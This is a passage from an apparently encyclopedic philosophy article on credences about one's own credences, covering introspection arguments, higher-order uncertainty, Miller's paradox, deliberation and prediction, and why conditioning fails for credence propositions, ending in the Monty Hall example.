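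Roush (2016), in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, examines two such arguments and rejects both. Roush first splits introspection into two conditions. Confidence is the condition that for any proposition and any number x, you are either certain that your credence is x or certain that it is not. Accuracy is the condition that if you are certain your credence is x, then it is x. (Where every exact value has probability 0, someone with no idea of her own credence meets both conditions, so Samet's definition is safer for infinite models.)

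The direct argument comes from a 1973 paper by Soshichi Uchii. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.8, and she is 0.9 sure that her credence is 0.8. She will consider 90 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if her credence in rain is 0.8. If she sells the ticket to a bookmaker at that price, she owes him a dollar and loses 10 cents. If instead she were certain of a credence she did not have, she would pay a dollar for a worthless ticket. In both cases, she loses in every possibility where she has her actual credences.

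Roush answers with the example of a coin that has landed heads but is still covered. Someone who is 0.9 sure of heads will sell a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 90 cents, and she will lose 10 cents in every possibility where the coin landed heads. Nobody thinks this makes her irrational, since for all she knows it landed tails. Ann's credence in rain could also have been different. The direct argument leaves out the possibilities where it is different, and Ann is entitled to do the same only if she already knows her credence, which is the point in dispute. Theorists usually hold a bettor's credences fixed because they determine the prices she accepts. But the price Ann accepts for a ticket on her own credence depends on her credence about that credence, so only the second needs to stay fixed.

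The indirect argument is for Self-Respect, which implies Accuracy. Suppose Ann is 0.5 sure that her credence in rain is 0.5, and her credence in rain conditional on that is 0.7. She pays 70 cents for a dollar ticket on rain that is void unless her credence in rain is 0.5. If her credence is 0.5, she also sells an ordinary dollar ticket on rain for 50 cents. She pays another 5 cents for a ticket worth 10 cents if her credence is 0.5. If her credence is 0.5, she loses 20 cents on the first two tickets whether or not it rains and gains 5 cents on the third, for a net loss of 15 cents. If her credence is not 0.5, the first ticket is void, she never sells the second, and she loses the 5 cents she paid for the third.

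This argument is better, because it covers the possibilities where Ann's credence is not 0.5. Roush objects that it combines prices Ann need not accept in the same state. Suppose Ann treats the bare fact that she has a certain credence in rain as no evidence about rain, a policy Roush calls No Gratuitous Interference. Her conditional credence in rain then always equals her credence in rain. If her credence is 0.5, she will also pay only 50 cents for the conditional ticket, so the bookmaker has no price difference to exploit. If her credence is 0.7, she will pay 70 cents, but the ticket is void. The Ann who is 0.9 sure of her credence already follows this policy, since her credence in rain is 0.8 given either of the credences she thinks she may have.

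Roush limits the policy to cases where no other probability statement that Ann has an opinion about is relevant. This limit excludes propositions about her own credences, which the proof above relies on. Roush's reply therefore shows how someone unsure of her own credences can bet safely on the weather, but not that she can bet safely on everything.

### Finding out what one believes

Roush claims that people might not know their own credences. The claim relies on Frank Ramsey's view that a credence is a disposition to act, since people can be wrong about how they are disposed to act. For example, someone who sincerely denies thinking women less competent may still rate a woman's application lower than a man's identical one. If a credence were instead a feeling, it would be hard to see how anyone could have one without noticing. Dogramaci's *Knowing Our Degrees of Belief* defends the rival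 view that people have a special kind of introspective access to their degrees of belief.

Roush also argues that uncertainty about one's own beliefs can be beneficial. Suppose a manager who is certain that they are unbiased takes no precautions when hiring, while one who is uncertain removes the names from applications. In each cell of Roush's illustration, the first number is the payoff from hiring well, and the second is the payoff from being right about oneself.

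| | Certain of being unbiased | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Biased | −2 − 1 = −3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The uncertain manager avoids the worst outcome, but only in comparison with someone whose certainty may be false. An introspective manager would get 4 if unbiased and 3 if biased, because she would know about the bias and take precautions. The uncertain manager does no better in either case. Uncertainty is therefore the safer policy for people who cannot directly observe their own beliefs. They have good reason not to fake certainty, though this doesn't make ignorance better than knowing what one believes.

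If credences are dispositions to act, Ann can discover hers by acting. Zollman and Dorst apply this to the coin agent. Suppose she is offered a ticket for 99 cents that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. She will buy it if she is certain of heads and refuse it if her credence is 0.5. If she knows that she acts reliably on her credences, she can infer from her refusal that she is not certain of heads, and hence that the coin landed tails. She is then introspective. But she would learn nothing by accepting a bet that wins two dollars on heads and loses one on tails, because it is attractive to her with either credence.

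Zollman and Dorst conclude that an agent's introspection can fail lastingly only if the link between her beliefs and her actions is unreliable or suspected to be. They leave open how much blame she deserves for not testing herself. It might be a fault in reasoning, like failing to draw an obvious conclusion, or it might be no more a fault in reasoning than failing to use a brain scanner. The same question affects their assessment of bets about her later credences.

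Ordinary self-doubt is another reason to question whether rational agents must be certain of their own credences. In Roush's *Second Guessing*, a witness to a murder is 0.95 confident that John did it, and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. It seems that she should become less confident. Roush's rule is that if you believe your credence in A is n, and that A has an objective probability of z when you have that credence, your credence in A should be z. If z is 0.7, the witness should move to 0.7. But if she obeys the probability rules and is certain that her credence is 0.95, then her credence that John did it, conditional on her having that credence, must also be 0.95. Roush concludes that rationality does not require such certainty. Another option is to let the witness be certain of her credence but unsure whether it is the one she ought to have.

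### What one believes and what one ought to believe

To keep actual and warranted credences apart, Dorst's *Higher-Order Uncertainty* gives each state a separate function for each. A pilot has worked out that an altitude is safe, and then hears over the radio that lack of oxygen may be impairing her reasoning. Her actual credences are the same in every state:

| State | Altitude | Warranted credence in "safe" | Her actual credence in the state |
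|---|---|---|---|
| a | safe | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| b | safe | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| c | not safe | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| d | not safe | 0.6 | 0.15 |

The pilot's credence that the altitude is safe is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. It is 0.7 in all four states, so she is certain that it is 0.7 and is therefore introspective. But she gives a total of 0.25 to b and d, where her credence ought to be 0.6, so she is uncertain what her credence ought to be. Dorst calls this higher-order uncertainty. She satisfies Self-Respect but not the corresponding principle about warranted credences, because her credence in "safe", given that the warranted credence is 0.7, is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. The theorem about Self-Respect applies here too, since the mathematics is the same. If warranted credences always obeyed the corresponding principle, the evidence could never warrant doubt about what it warrants.

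Dorst argues that evidence often warrants doubt about what credence it warrants. Suppose you and another judge have heard the same case, have the same standards of reasoning, and can reach the truth only through the evidence. If you were certain what credence the evidence warranted, learning that the other judge was less confident than you would give you no reason to change your credence. Most people think it gives you some reason, so you should have been uncertain. One can reply that a judge who has assessed the evidence correctly should ignore the disagreement. The thought behind this reply is that nobody can fairly criticise you for breaking a requirement you could not have been sure of.

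None of this counts directly against introspection. Dorst's pilot has it, and his second argument, about disagreement between jurors, assumes that you should be certain of your actual credence. A case by Timothy Williamson provides the connection with introspection. A clock has twelve positions, no markings and a single hand. You glance at it, and your evidence narrows the hand's position to within one place. If it points to 2, you should give 1/3 to each of 1, 2 and 3, and if it points to 3, you should give 1/3 to each of 2, 3 and 4. When it points to 2, you cannot rule out 3, so you should be unsure whether your credence in 1 ought to be 1/3 or 0.

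If the clock's hand points to an odd number, the two neighbouring positions are even, so your credence in "odd" should be 1/3. If it points to an even number, your credence in "odd" should be 2/3. Samet's two-state agent has the same credences about rain. As Dorst notes, the credence warranted by looking at the clock is then certain to favour the wrong side, so anyone offered an even-money bet on the question should prefer not to look. Some take this as a sign that the evidence has been misdescribed.

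If the description is right, a person who glances at the clock cannot be certain both of what her credences are and that she has responded to the evidence as she should. If she were certain of both, she would work out exactly where the hand points. So if she is certain of her credences, she must doubt that she has responded as she should. If she is instead certain that she has responded as she should, she is certain that her credences are the warranted ones, and since she is unsure which credences are warranted, she is unsure which credences she has.

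## Arguments for and against counting credences among the possibilities

Belief spaces let a theorist include an agent's credences among the possibilities without contradiction. Savage saw little need to do so, and an agent who is certain of her own credences does not seem to need states in which they are different.

### What a worldly model leaves out

The simplest argument for inclusion is that a model of someone's opinions should cover everything she is more or less confident of, and people are more or less confident of their own opinions. In an example from Kyburg's *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013, first presented in 1987), someone may be almost certain that the probability of heads on a coin toss is a half, but put the probability that a woman in a blue suit will choose a blue tie at 0.8 and be no more than 50% confident of that judgment. People can also bet on credences. At breakfast,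 Ann and Bob could bet on whether Ann's credence in rain will be at least 0.6 at noon, and settle the bet by seeing what she would pay then for a ticket on rain.

A defender of Savage's small worlds can accept both premises if a model need not cover everything. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, distinguishes complete from partial models. If a complete model assigns no number to a proposition, the agent has no credence in it, whereas a partial model may omit credences she has. The two-state model of rain could be partial.

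A partial model is good enough only if its omissions don't matter to the problem, and in some problems they do. Suppose Ann is planning her day at breakfast, and will call a taxi at noon if her credence in rain is then 0.8. She misreads the barometer one time in ten. If the theorist uses "the barometer is falling" in place of "my credence will be 0.8", Ann's probability that the barometer is steady and she calls a taxi is 0. In the eight-state model, which includes her noon credence, it is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The examples of the sleepless doctor and Harsanyi's sellers also require credence propositions. The Monty Hall puzzle gives a further reason to include them, because it matters there how the contestant learned a fact.

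Theorists also need credence propositions to state principles about how present and later credences should fit together. Samet imagines asking John this question in the 1990s: given that next month he will think it at least 0.3 probable that Clinton will complete his term, and at least 0.8 probable that Saddam Hussein will still rule in 2010, does he agree now that the probabilities are at least 0.3 and 0.8? Samet defines a Bayesian agent as one who answers yes to every question of this form. The questions must cover at least two events at a time, and two are enough for the definition. The ratio formula gives John an answer only if the condition, that he will have those credences next month, has a probability. A critic might state the principle outside the model, as a link between John's present credence function and his later ones. But John must still weigh the possible later functions by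 how likely he thinks each is, and those weights are credences in credence propositions.

Credence propositions can also explain changes of opinion that conditioning on worldly facts cannot. Suppose Ann glimpses the barometer in poor light, and her credence that it is falling moves to 0.7 without her learning whether it is falling or steady. Richard Jeffrey proposed that she should keep her conditional credences in rain, 0.8 if the barometer is falling and 0.2 if it is steady, and average them using her new credences as weights. Her credence in rain becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Kyburg reports that Brian Skyrms derived this rule from credences about credences. In the derivation, Ann conditions on the proposition that her credence in a falling barometer is now 0.7. The derivation assumes that, given this proposition, the probability that the barometer is falling is 0.7. It also assumes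 that, given whether the barometer is falling, her credence about it is no further evidence about rain. Kyburg finds the second assumption reasonable when the conditional probabilities come from known statistics, but not when they are themselves in question.

### Can a probability have a probability?

De Finetti doubted that a probability can itself have a probability, because probabilities belong to events, and an event either happens or does not. Someone who says that rain has probability 0.8 is expressing an opinion, and in his view no event would make that assertion true. Pearl (2013, first presented in 1987), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, adds that we cannot check the assertion by observing the weather, because once the afternoon is over, the probability of rain is 1 or 0, not 0.8. Pearl also raises the difficulty for credences. If we measure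 how certain we are of propositions with a mental thermometer, it is unclear how we could use it on the readings of a thermometer.

The objection confuses two statements. When Ann says that rain has probability 0.8, she expresses her credence. When Bob says that Ann's credence in rain is 0.8, he describes her, and his statement is true or false regardless of whether it rains. Only Bob's statement is a credence proposition. Pearl gives a similar answer, treating "the probability of A is p" as a report of a private event, namely that someone's procedure for assessing A has produced the result p.

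This answer doesn't depend on whether probability judgments can be true. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that they are neither true nor false, but it can still be true that Levi makes one. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024), in *Belief about Probability*, hold instead that a credence is a belief about how probable the evidence makes something. Such a belief is true or false relative to a body of evidence, and each of us should judge it by our own evidence. They add that whether someone has the belief is plausibly not relative to a body of evidence. Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, finds the addition rule less problematic for probabilities of probabilities than for ordinary ones.

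### Miller's substitution

Miller's paradox, in which a substitution for r seems to give every proposition probability 1/2, would make credence propositions useless even if they made sense. Write P for the outer probability and pr for the inner one, so that the principle is P(A given pr(A) = r) = r for every number r. Miller's substitution turns it into

P(A given pr(A) = pr(not-A)) = pr(not-A).

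In *Probability as a Modal Operator* (2013, first presented in 1988), Frisch and Haddawy describe a case in which we can check both versions. A bag holds two double-headed coins, three fair ones and five double-tailed ones. Someone draws a coin and tosses it. Let pr be the chance of a result given the coin drawn, so pr(heads) is 1, 0.5 or 0, and let P be our probability before we know which coin it is. P(heads) is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. If pr(heads) is 0.5, the coin is fair, so P(heads | pr(heads) = 0.5) is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, as the principle requires.

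In Miller's version, the condition that pr(heads) equals pr(tails) again picks out the fair coins, and the left side is again 0.5. But the right side, pr(tails), is 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on the coin, so the equation compares a number with a quantity that has no single value. If we replace pr(tails) with our overall probability of tails, we get 0.5 = 0.65, which is false. The principle holds for numbers, so neither result counts against it.

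Miller's derivation makes a mistake that is easy to see in an example outside probability. For every number s, if a prize were s pounds, the winner would receive s pounds. Substituting "100 minus the prize" for s gives "if the prize were 100 minus the prize, the winner would receive 100 minus the prize." Under that supposition the prize would be 50 pounds, so the winner would receive 50. But if the prize is actually 30 pounds, someone who works out the first "100 minus the prize" under the supposition and the second from the actual prize will conclude that the winner would receive 70.

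### Are second-order probabilities redundant?

Kyburg argues that we can always replace probabilities of probabilities with an ordinary joint distribution. Suppose a person is unsure which of several probability functions is correct, and gives the function Pᵢ a second-order probability PP(i). Her probability for a state w must then be the average

P(w) = sum over i of PP(i) × Pᵢ(w),

since otherwise a cunning bettor could take advantage of her. When she calculates the expected value of an act, each combination of function and state gets the weight PP(i) × Pᵢ(w). These weights are an ordinary probability distribution over the combinations, and PP is only part of it. Kyburg concludes that second-order probabilities contribute nothing conceptually, although they may sometimes simplify a calculation.

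Ann gives probability 0.5 to her noon credence in rain being 0.8 and 0.5 to its being 0.2. Kyburg's construction therefore gives the four combinations of weather and credence probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, which are also the priors of the four-state belief space. Kyburg has shown that Ann doesn't need a separate kind of probability for her credences, but a belief space doesn't use one either. Each of his combinations also specifies a probability function as well as a state of the world, so the model still includes propositions about credences.

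To remove credences from the possibilities, a theorist would have to add up the probabilities of the combinations that include rain and keep only the total. Kyburg grants that this can lose information, because many joint distributions have the same totals. Pearl gives an example in which the loss is large. A defective machine makes 49% double-headed coins, 49% double-tailed coins and 2% fair ones. A coin from this machine has probability 0.5 of landing heads on the first toss, as a fair coin does. After one head, the probability of another is (0.49 + 0.02 × 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.99, whereas for a coin known to be fair it is still 0.5.

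Frisch and Haddawy object that Kyburg's averaging rule can fail, and that the joint distribution relies on the stronger principle used in Miller's paradox. Suppose Ann regards her noon opinion as irrelevant to the weather:

| | Rain, credence 0.8 | No rain, credence 0.8 | Rain, credence 0.2 | No rain, credence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's prior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product of PP and noon credence | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

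Her prior in rain is 0.5, which is also the average of her possible noon credences, so she obeys the averaging rule. But the products are not her probabilities. They are correct only for someone whose current credence in rain, conditional on her noon credence being 0.8, is also 0.8. A theorist who wants to describe people who don't trust their later opinions has to start with a joint distribution that includes propositions about their credences.

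Pearl gives a different argument that counting credences among the possibilities is redundant. It starts from de Finetti's 1977 suggestion that we are unsure of a probability when facts we don't know would change it. Suppose a disreputable gambler hands us a coin, and we give 0.8 to its being fair, 0.1 to its having a 0.6 chance of heads and 0.1 to its having a 0.4 chance. Our probability of heads is 0.5, as it is for a coin from our pocket. But for the gambler's coin, an ordinary model already contains a spread of values around 0.5, with a variance of 0.002, and this spread represents our lack of confidence. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) presents a similar view, that higher-order probabilities exist but derive entirely from the original model.

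It is hard to decide which unknown facts should count. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if a coin lands heads. Given whether the bell rings, the probability of heads is 1 or 0, which is the widest possible spread, but adding the bell makes nobody less confident that an ordinary coin has probability 0.5 of landing heads. Pearl therefore excludes the effects of the event and counts its direct causes, along with the direct causes of anything already observed. This fits the examples, but the probabilities alone then do not determine how confident we are, so the theorist must also specify what causes what. Even with the causes of rain in the model, Ann's actual credence at noon may depend on a misread dial or a sleepless night. Pearl's method gives the credence she would have if she took account of the relevant facts correctly, which is what she wants to know only if she is sure that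 she will.

### Idle propositions

An introspective agent gives every proposition about her own present credences probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Uchii (2022, first published in 1973), in *Higher Order Probabilities and Coherence*, makes it a condition of coherence that your credence in h is p if and only if you are certain that it is p. If B has probability 1, the probability of A and B equals that of A, so B is independent of every proposition. Learning B changes no credence, and states where B is false add nothing to any expectation. If Ann knows that her present credence in rain is 0.8, the states where it is 0.2 have probability 0, so she can delete them and keep only rain and no rain.

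This argument is sound, but it applies to few cases. At breakfast Ann may be certain that her credence in rain is now 0.5 and have no idea whether it will be 0.8 or 0.2 at noon. All four states (rain or no rain, with a noon credence of 0.8 or 0.2) then have positive probability, and deleting any of them would change her opinion. Bob has no grounds for deleting the states in which Ann believes something else unless he knows what she believes.

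The argument doesn't apply to agents who lack self-knowledge. In Zollman and Dorst's example, an agent's credence in heads depends on how a coin landed, so she would learn as much from finding out her present credence as from looking at the coin.

An introspective agent may still need the idle states if she is choosing what to believe. A student whose confidence affects her exam result has to compare her present credence with others that she assigns probability 0 to having. She cannot do this with expectations weighted by her present credences, because the alternatives have weight 0. She needs both the idle states and some way of supposing that they are actual.

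### Predicting what one is deciding

Levi and Spohn hold that a person who is deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to her options. If this view extended to credences, the student should not assign a probability to the credence she is about to settle on. Spohn wrote in 1977 that it is absurd for a person to have probabilities for things "under his control and which he can actualize as he pleases". He now includes credence propositions in his own models.

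One argument, as Rabinowicz summarises it in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, is that willingness to bet on an option depends on the net gain and not on the odds. Suppose white wine is worth $3 more to Ann than red. She will pay $96 for a ticket that pays $100 if she chooses red, because the $4 gain is more than the $3 she loses by giving up the white. But she will refuse to pay $2 for a ticket that pays $4 if she chooses red, because the $2 gain is less than that loss. If betting prices measured credences, her credence in choosing red would be at least 0.96 by the first bet and below 0.5 by the second. It cannot be both, so the argument concludes that she has no such credence.

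In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek answers that credences are not betting prices. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less so if a million dollars depended on it, because he would lie awake worrying. The bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure, and so does a bet on which wine one will choose. Hájek also notes that deliberation doesn't appear in the argument, so it would rule out credences about any of one's future acts, which Spohn and Levi both allow.

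Levi has a more elaborate argument:

1. If a credence is to serve in calculating expected values, it must equal the price at which the person would bet.
2. Someone who prefers white to red will pay up to the full stake for a bet that she will choose white, because she can take the bet and choose white.
3. She must therefore be certain that she will choose white.
4. An option must be a serious possibility, meaning that she has not ruled it out. Red is therefore no longer an option.
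5. The principles of rational choice then never exclude anything, because the only options left are the ones they permit.

Levi rejects this conclusion because it makes the principles of choice vacuous, although he does not think that a person who accepts it contradicts herself. To avoid the conclusion, he denies that she has credences in her options.

Rabinowicz replied that someone may be prepared to take the bet and choose white together without being prepared to take the bet on its own, because she may doubt that she will go through with the choice. Levi answered that a deliberator controls both the bet and the choice, so she has no such doubt, and that if she lacks control over the choice she is not deliberating. That answer defends the second step but does not defend the others. Hájek points out that a rational person need not be certain of her own rationality. Even if she is, she may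 still have to work out which choice is rational, and until she does, every option remains possible for her. This reply is hard to reject, because someone who already knew the answer would have nothing to deliberate about. Hájek adds that being sure she won't choose red does not make her unable to choose it.

Spohn also argued that probabilities for acts are useless, since what matters in choosing is how good each act's results would be. Levi calls them a useless epiphenomenon. Elliott, whom Hájek quotes, replies that in Savage's theory the values we place on events are equally useless for choosing, yet we do care which events happen. Elliott also shows that leaving out probabilities for acts rules out other credences. Savage's states leave open what the person will do and usually what will result. If whether she eats dinner tomorrow depends partly on her own actions, she therefore cannot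 have any credence in such a model that she will eat it. In a similar example from Hájek, you are deciding between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you choose Iraq, so you cannot have any credence that she will worry.

Other theories do use these probabilities. In Skyrms's account of deliberation, a person starts with credences about which option she will choose, calculates each option's expected value, and raises her credence in those with a higher expected value than her present state of indecision. She repeats this until she reaches a decision. On this account, deliberation consists largely of revising credences about one's own acts.

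Some of the dispute may be verbal. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* attributes much of it to different uses of words such as "intention", "prediction" and "belief". The thesis holds in Ramsey's framework, where behaviour defines credences, but fails in a trivial extension of it. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, also find a valid core in the thesis and some disagreements that are only terminological. Vavova replies in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. She presents the issue as whether a deliberator may rationally take account of evidence about what she is likely to do.

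To extend the thesis from acts to credences, we need the further premise that forming a credence is a decision. For most people it isn't one in Spohn's sense, because they cannot believe whatever they please. Ann can order red wine because someone pays her to, but she cannot become 0.8 confident of rain for the same reason. She therefore cannot simply make herself win a bet on what her credence will be, as she can with a bet on her choice of wine, so the odds of the bet on her credence matter to her. The extension is natural on Levi's view, however. As a pragmatist, he thinks we should justify a change of opinion as we justify an act, by showing that it is at least as good as the alternatives given our goals.

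Even so, the thesis would exclude little. Levi allows people to predict choices that they are not currently making. Ann could therefore have a credence at breakfast about her credence at noon, and lose it only while she was making up her mind about the weather. Levi also requires every option to be a serious possibility. Applied to credences, this means each credence Ann might settle on must be among her possibilities. The thesis denies that those possibilities have probabilities. A theorist could represent this with states that differ in Ann's credence and an algebra that omits the propositions distinguishing them. Samet's measurability condition excludes this combination.

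### Doubts about doubts

The last objection goes back to Hume. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.8, but she is only 0.9 sure of this. It seems she should lower her credence to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If she is also only 0.9 sure of her 0.9, she should lower it again, to about 0.65. After ten such steps it is 0.28, and it approaches 0 as the steps continue. If having opinions about her own opinions had this effect, Ann would be better off without them.

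But the same reasoning would lower Ann's credence in no rain from 0.2 to 0.18. After one step the two credences would add up to 0.9, although it is certain that it will either rain or not. The missing 0.1 belongs to the possibility that her credence in rain is not 0.8. By Kyburg's averaging rule, she must include what her credence in rain would be in that case. If it would also be 0.8, as in the model where she is 0.9 sure of her credence, the missing part contributes 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and her credence stays at 0.8. If it would be 0.5, the result is 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77, and if it would be 1, the result is 0.82. However often she repeats the step, the average cannot fall below the lowest value averaged. Doubt about her own credence may give Ann a good reason to be less confident of rain, but only if the alternative credences she considers are lower than 0.8.

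*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) raises a related worry about where the levels end. At some level there must be either an exact probability or an unmeasured uncertainty. If it is exact, it seems odd that the probability of a distribution should be certain when the distribution itself is not. In a belief space, however, a probability can be exact without being certain. The map fixes Ann's credences of every order in each state, and she can be unsure at every level which state she is in. The paper also argues that higher levels are no more reliable than lower ones, and this point still holds. A small error in a credence about a credence can change a decision, just as one in a credence about rain can.

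### Which credences the objections affect

De Finetti's doubt, Miller's paradox and the erosion argument would count against propositions about credences at any time, but all three fail. The idleness argument applies only to present credences, and only if the agent is introspective. The thesis about deliberation, if it extends to credences at all, applies only to the credence a person is now forming. The redundancy argument matters mainly for future credences, where a worldly fact can replace a credence proposition if the agent is sure to learn the fact and respond to it correctly.

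Savage's cook can therefore leave their own confidence out of the model if they know how confident they are and will learn nothing more before breaking the egg. Ann can do the same at noon, once she has formed an opinion about the rain and knows what that opinion is. At breakfast, she can do so only if she is sure she will read the barometer correctly.

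## Why learning a fact is not always conditioning on it

When a model includes propositions about Ann's credences, conditioning on a fact can give the wrong result. Learning the fact changes her credences, so a proposition about them that was true before may be false afterwards.

### Certain of heads, given heads

Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, gives a simple example. A fair coin has landed under a cup. Ann's credence in heads is 0.5, and she is certain that it is 0.5. She therefore gives probability 0 to being certain of heads, and also to the combination of heads and her being certain of heads. By the ratio formula,

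c(I am certain of heads given heads) = 0 / 0.5 = 0.

Now suppose Ann lifts the cup and sees heads. She becomes certain of heads, so if she is introspective, her credence in "I am certain of heads" should be 1. But conditioning on heads gives 0.

The 0 is right if Ann only supposes, without looking, that the coin landed heads, because she should not also suppose that she is certain of it. Campbell-Moore suggests that the ratio formula may be a good account of supposing in such cases, though not of learning.

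The mismatch is easy to see in a belief space with two states, heads and tails:

| | Before looking | After looking |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in heads if the coin landed heads | 0.5 | 1 |
| Credence in heads if the coin landed tails | 0.5 | 0 |
| States where "I am certain of heads" is true | none | heads |
| States where "my credence in heads is 0.5" is true | both | none |

Conditioning gives new probabilities to sets of states, but it doesn't change which set goes with which sentence. After the agent looks at the coin, "I am certain of heads" should go with the set containing the heads state, but the ratio formula still uses the empty set.

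Conditioning also never lowers a credence of 1. Before looking, Ann is certain that her credence in heads is 0.5. She will remain certain of this whatever she conditions on, even after her credence in heads has moved to 1. An introspective agent who revised all her opinions by conditioning would therefore be wrong about her own credences as soon as she learned anything that changed one of them.

### When conditioning is safe

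To describe learning correctly, Campbell-Moore changes the map t, which gives Ann's credences at each state. The theorist divides the states into sets that do not overlap, and Ann learns which set contains the actual state. If state w is in set S, her new credence in A at w is t(w)(A given S).

Suppose an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws one and tells Ann only whether it is yellow. If it is not, her credences in blue and red each rise from 1/3 to 1/2. The sentence "My credence in blue is 1/2" is false in every state before she is told, but true in the blue and red states afterwards. Conditioning her old credences on "the ball is not yellow" by the ratio formula therefore gives the sentence probability 0, while her new credences give it probability 1.

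However, both methods give "the ball is blue" a probability of 1/2, because it is true in the same state before and after Ann learns the fact. Campbell-Moore proves that the methods always agree on the probability of a proposition that isn't about credences, even if the proposition Ann learns is about her credences.

We can test this on a sentence about both the coin and Ann. A friend looks under the cup and tells her, "The coin landed heads, and your credence in heads is 0.5." Ann already knows her own credence, so before she hears the remark, it is true in exactly one state, heads. Conditioning on it correctly raises her credence in heads to 1. But it also raises her credence in the whole remark to 1, as conditioning on any proposition does. Her credence in the remark should now be 0, because although it was true when her friend said it, her certainty of heads has made the second half false.

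Conditioning goes wrong only when learning changes whether a credence proposition is true. If a second fair coin is under another cup, for example, learning how the first one landed leaves "my credence that the second coin landed heads is 0.5" true in every state, so both methods give it probability 1.

### Dating the credences

One repair is to include a time in every credence proposition. "My credence in heads at noon is 0.5" remains true after Ann looks at the coin, and "my credence in heads at 12:01 is 1" is a separate proposition. Each state specifies her credences at both times. If she is sure to look just after noon, there are still only two states: her credence in heads goes from 0.5 to 1 in one and from 0.5 to 0 in the other. Given heads, the ratio formula correctly assigns probability 1 to her being certain of heads at 12:01. If the friend's remark includes the time, it stays true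 and Ann can keep believing it.

This approach needs a larger model, with a map for each time at which Ann's opinions might change. The theorist also has to decide in advance how Ann may respond to what she learns. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance, whichever way the coin landed, that someone takes the cup away before Ann can look. Then the probability that she is certain of heads at 12:01, given heads, is only 0.9. But once she has seen heads, she should be certain that she is certain of heads. To get this result, she must condition on having seen heads, not just on heads.

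Dated credences also require Ann to know the time. If her clock has stopped, she may know what her credences are at noon and at 12:01 without knowing which of them she has now. "My credence in heads is now 0.5", like "it is now noon", can be true at one moment and false at the next, and conditioning cannot track such changes. If Ann is certain that it is noon, conditioning will never make her think that it is later. Gallow (2018), in *Updating for Externalists*, remarks that beliefs of this kind force us to qualify or reject conditioning as a general rule.

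*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2018) studies a well-known case of someone who doesn't know the time. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails they wake her again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget the first waking. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence in heads on waking should be 1/2 or 1/3. Halpern calls a model synchronous if the agent always knows the time. Dating works smoothly only in such models. Halpern traces the difficulty in Beauty's case to the lack of synchrony more than to the forgetting. The same problem arises for someone who forgets nothing but does not notice time passing.

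### Changing the model

A theorist can keep "my credence" undated by replacing the model whenever Ann learns something, as Campbell-Moore does by changing the map. Dynamic epistemic logic, the study of how knowledge changes as people receive information, similarly treats an announcement as an operation that turns one model into another. Campbell-Moore leaves open how closely the two approaches are related.

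Ann can still ask beforehand what she will believe after learning B, and Campbell-Moore defines a second kind of conditional probability to answer this. To find the probability of A after learning B, we find the states where A will be true in the new model and take their old probability given B. By this definition, the probability of "I am certain of heads" after learning heads is 1.

This repair doesn't require Ann to know the time, but it is less simple than ordinary probability. The ratio formula can't produce the new conditional probabilities from the old unconditional ones, and knowing which set of states a sentence corresponds to in the old model isn't enough to determine them either. Before Ann looks, "heads" and "heads, and my credence in heads is 0.5" are true in the same state, so they are the same proposition by the definition used so far. After she learns that the coin landed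 heads, the first should have credence 1 and the second 0. The theorist therefore has to track sentences, or some other rule for finding the right set in each new model.

Comparing credences across time is also harder. "My credence was 0.5 and is now 1" is about two models, so it has to refer to the earlier model or to a date. Campbell-Moore notes that with several agents, the simple rule describes an announcement that everyone hears. If Ann looks under the cup without Bob knowing, the model has to change in a more complicated way.

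### Leaving credences out

The third repair is to exclude propositions about credences from the model, as Savage's small worlds do. Then no proposition in the model changes its truth value when Ann learns something, and she can condition on facts about coins and weather as usual. But she can no longer use the model to assign probabilities to how confident she will be at noon.

Even for worldly propositions, conditioning is guaranteed to be safe only if the person learns B in every state where B is true. Campbell-Moore's rule meets this requirement because Ann learns whether B is true. In many situations, however, a person may learn B in only some of those states. A model that leaves out how she learned B can then give the wrong answer about the world.

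### Monty Hall

The best-known example is the Monty Hall problem. A prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and a contestant chooses door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, always opens one of the other two doors, but never the one with the prize. If the prize is behind neither, he tosses a fair coin to decide which to open. He opens door 3 and shows that the prize is not there. How confident should the contestant now be that it is behind door 1?

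If the states specify only where the prize is, she conditions on "the prize is not behind door 3". This proposition has probability 2/3, and door 1 accounts for half of it, so the answer is 1/2. But she has also learned that the host told her this, which requires a model with more states:

| | Host opens door 2 | Host opens door 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prize behind door 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Prize behind door 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
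| Prize behind door 3 | 1/3 | 0 |

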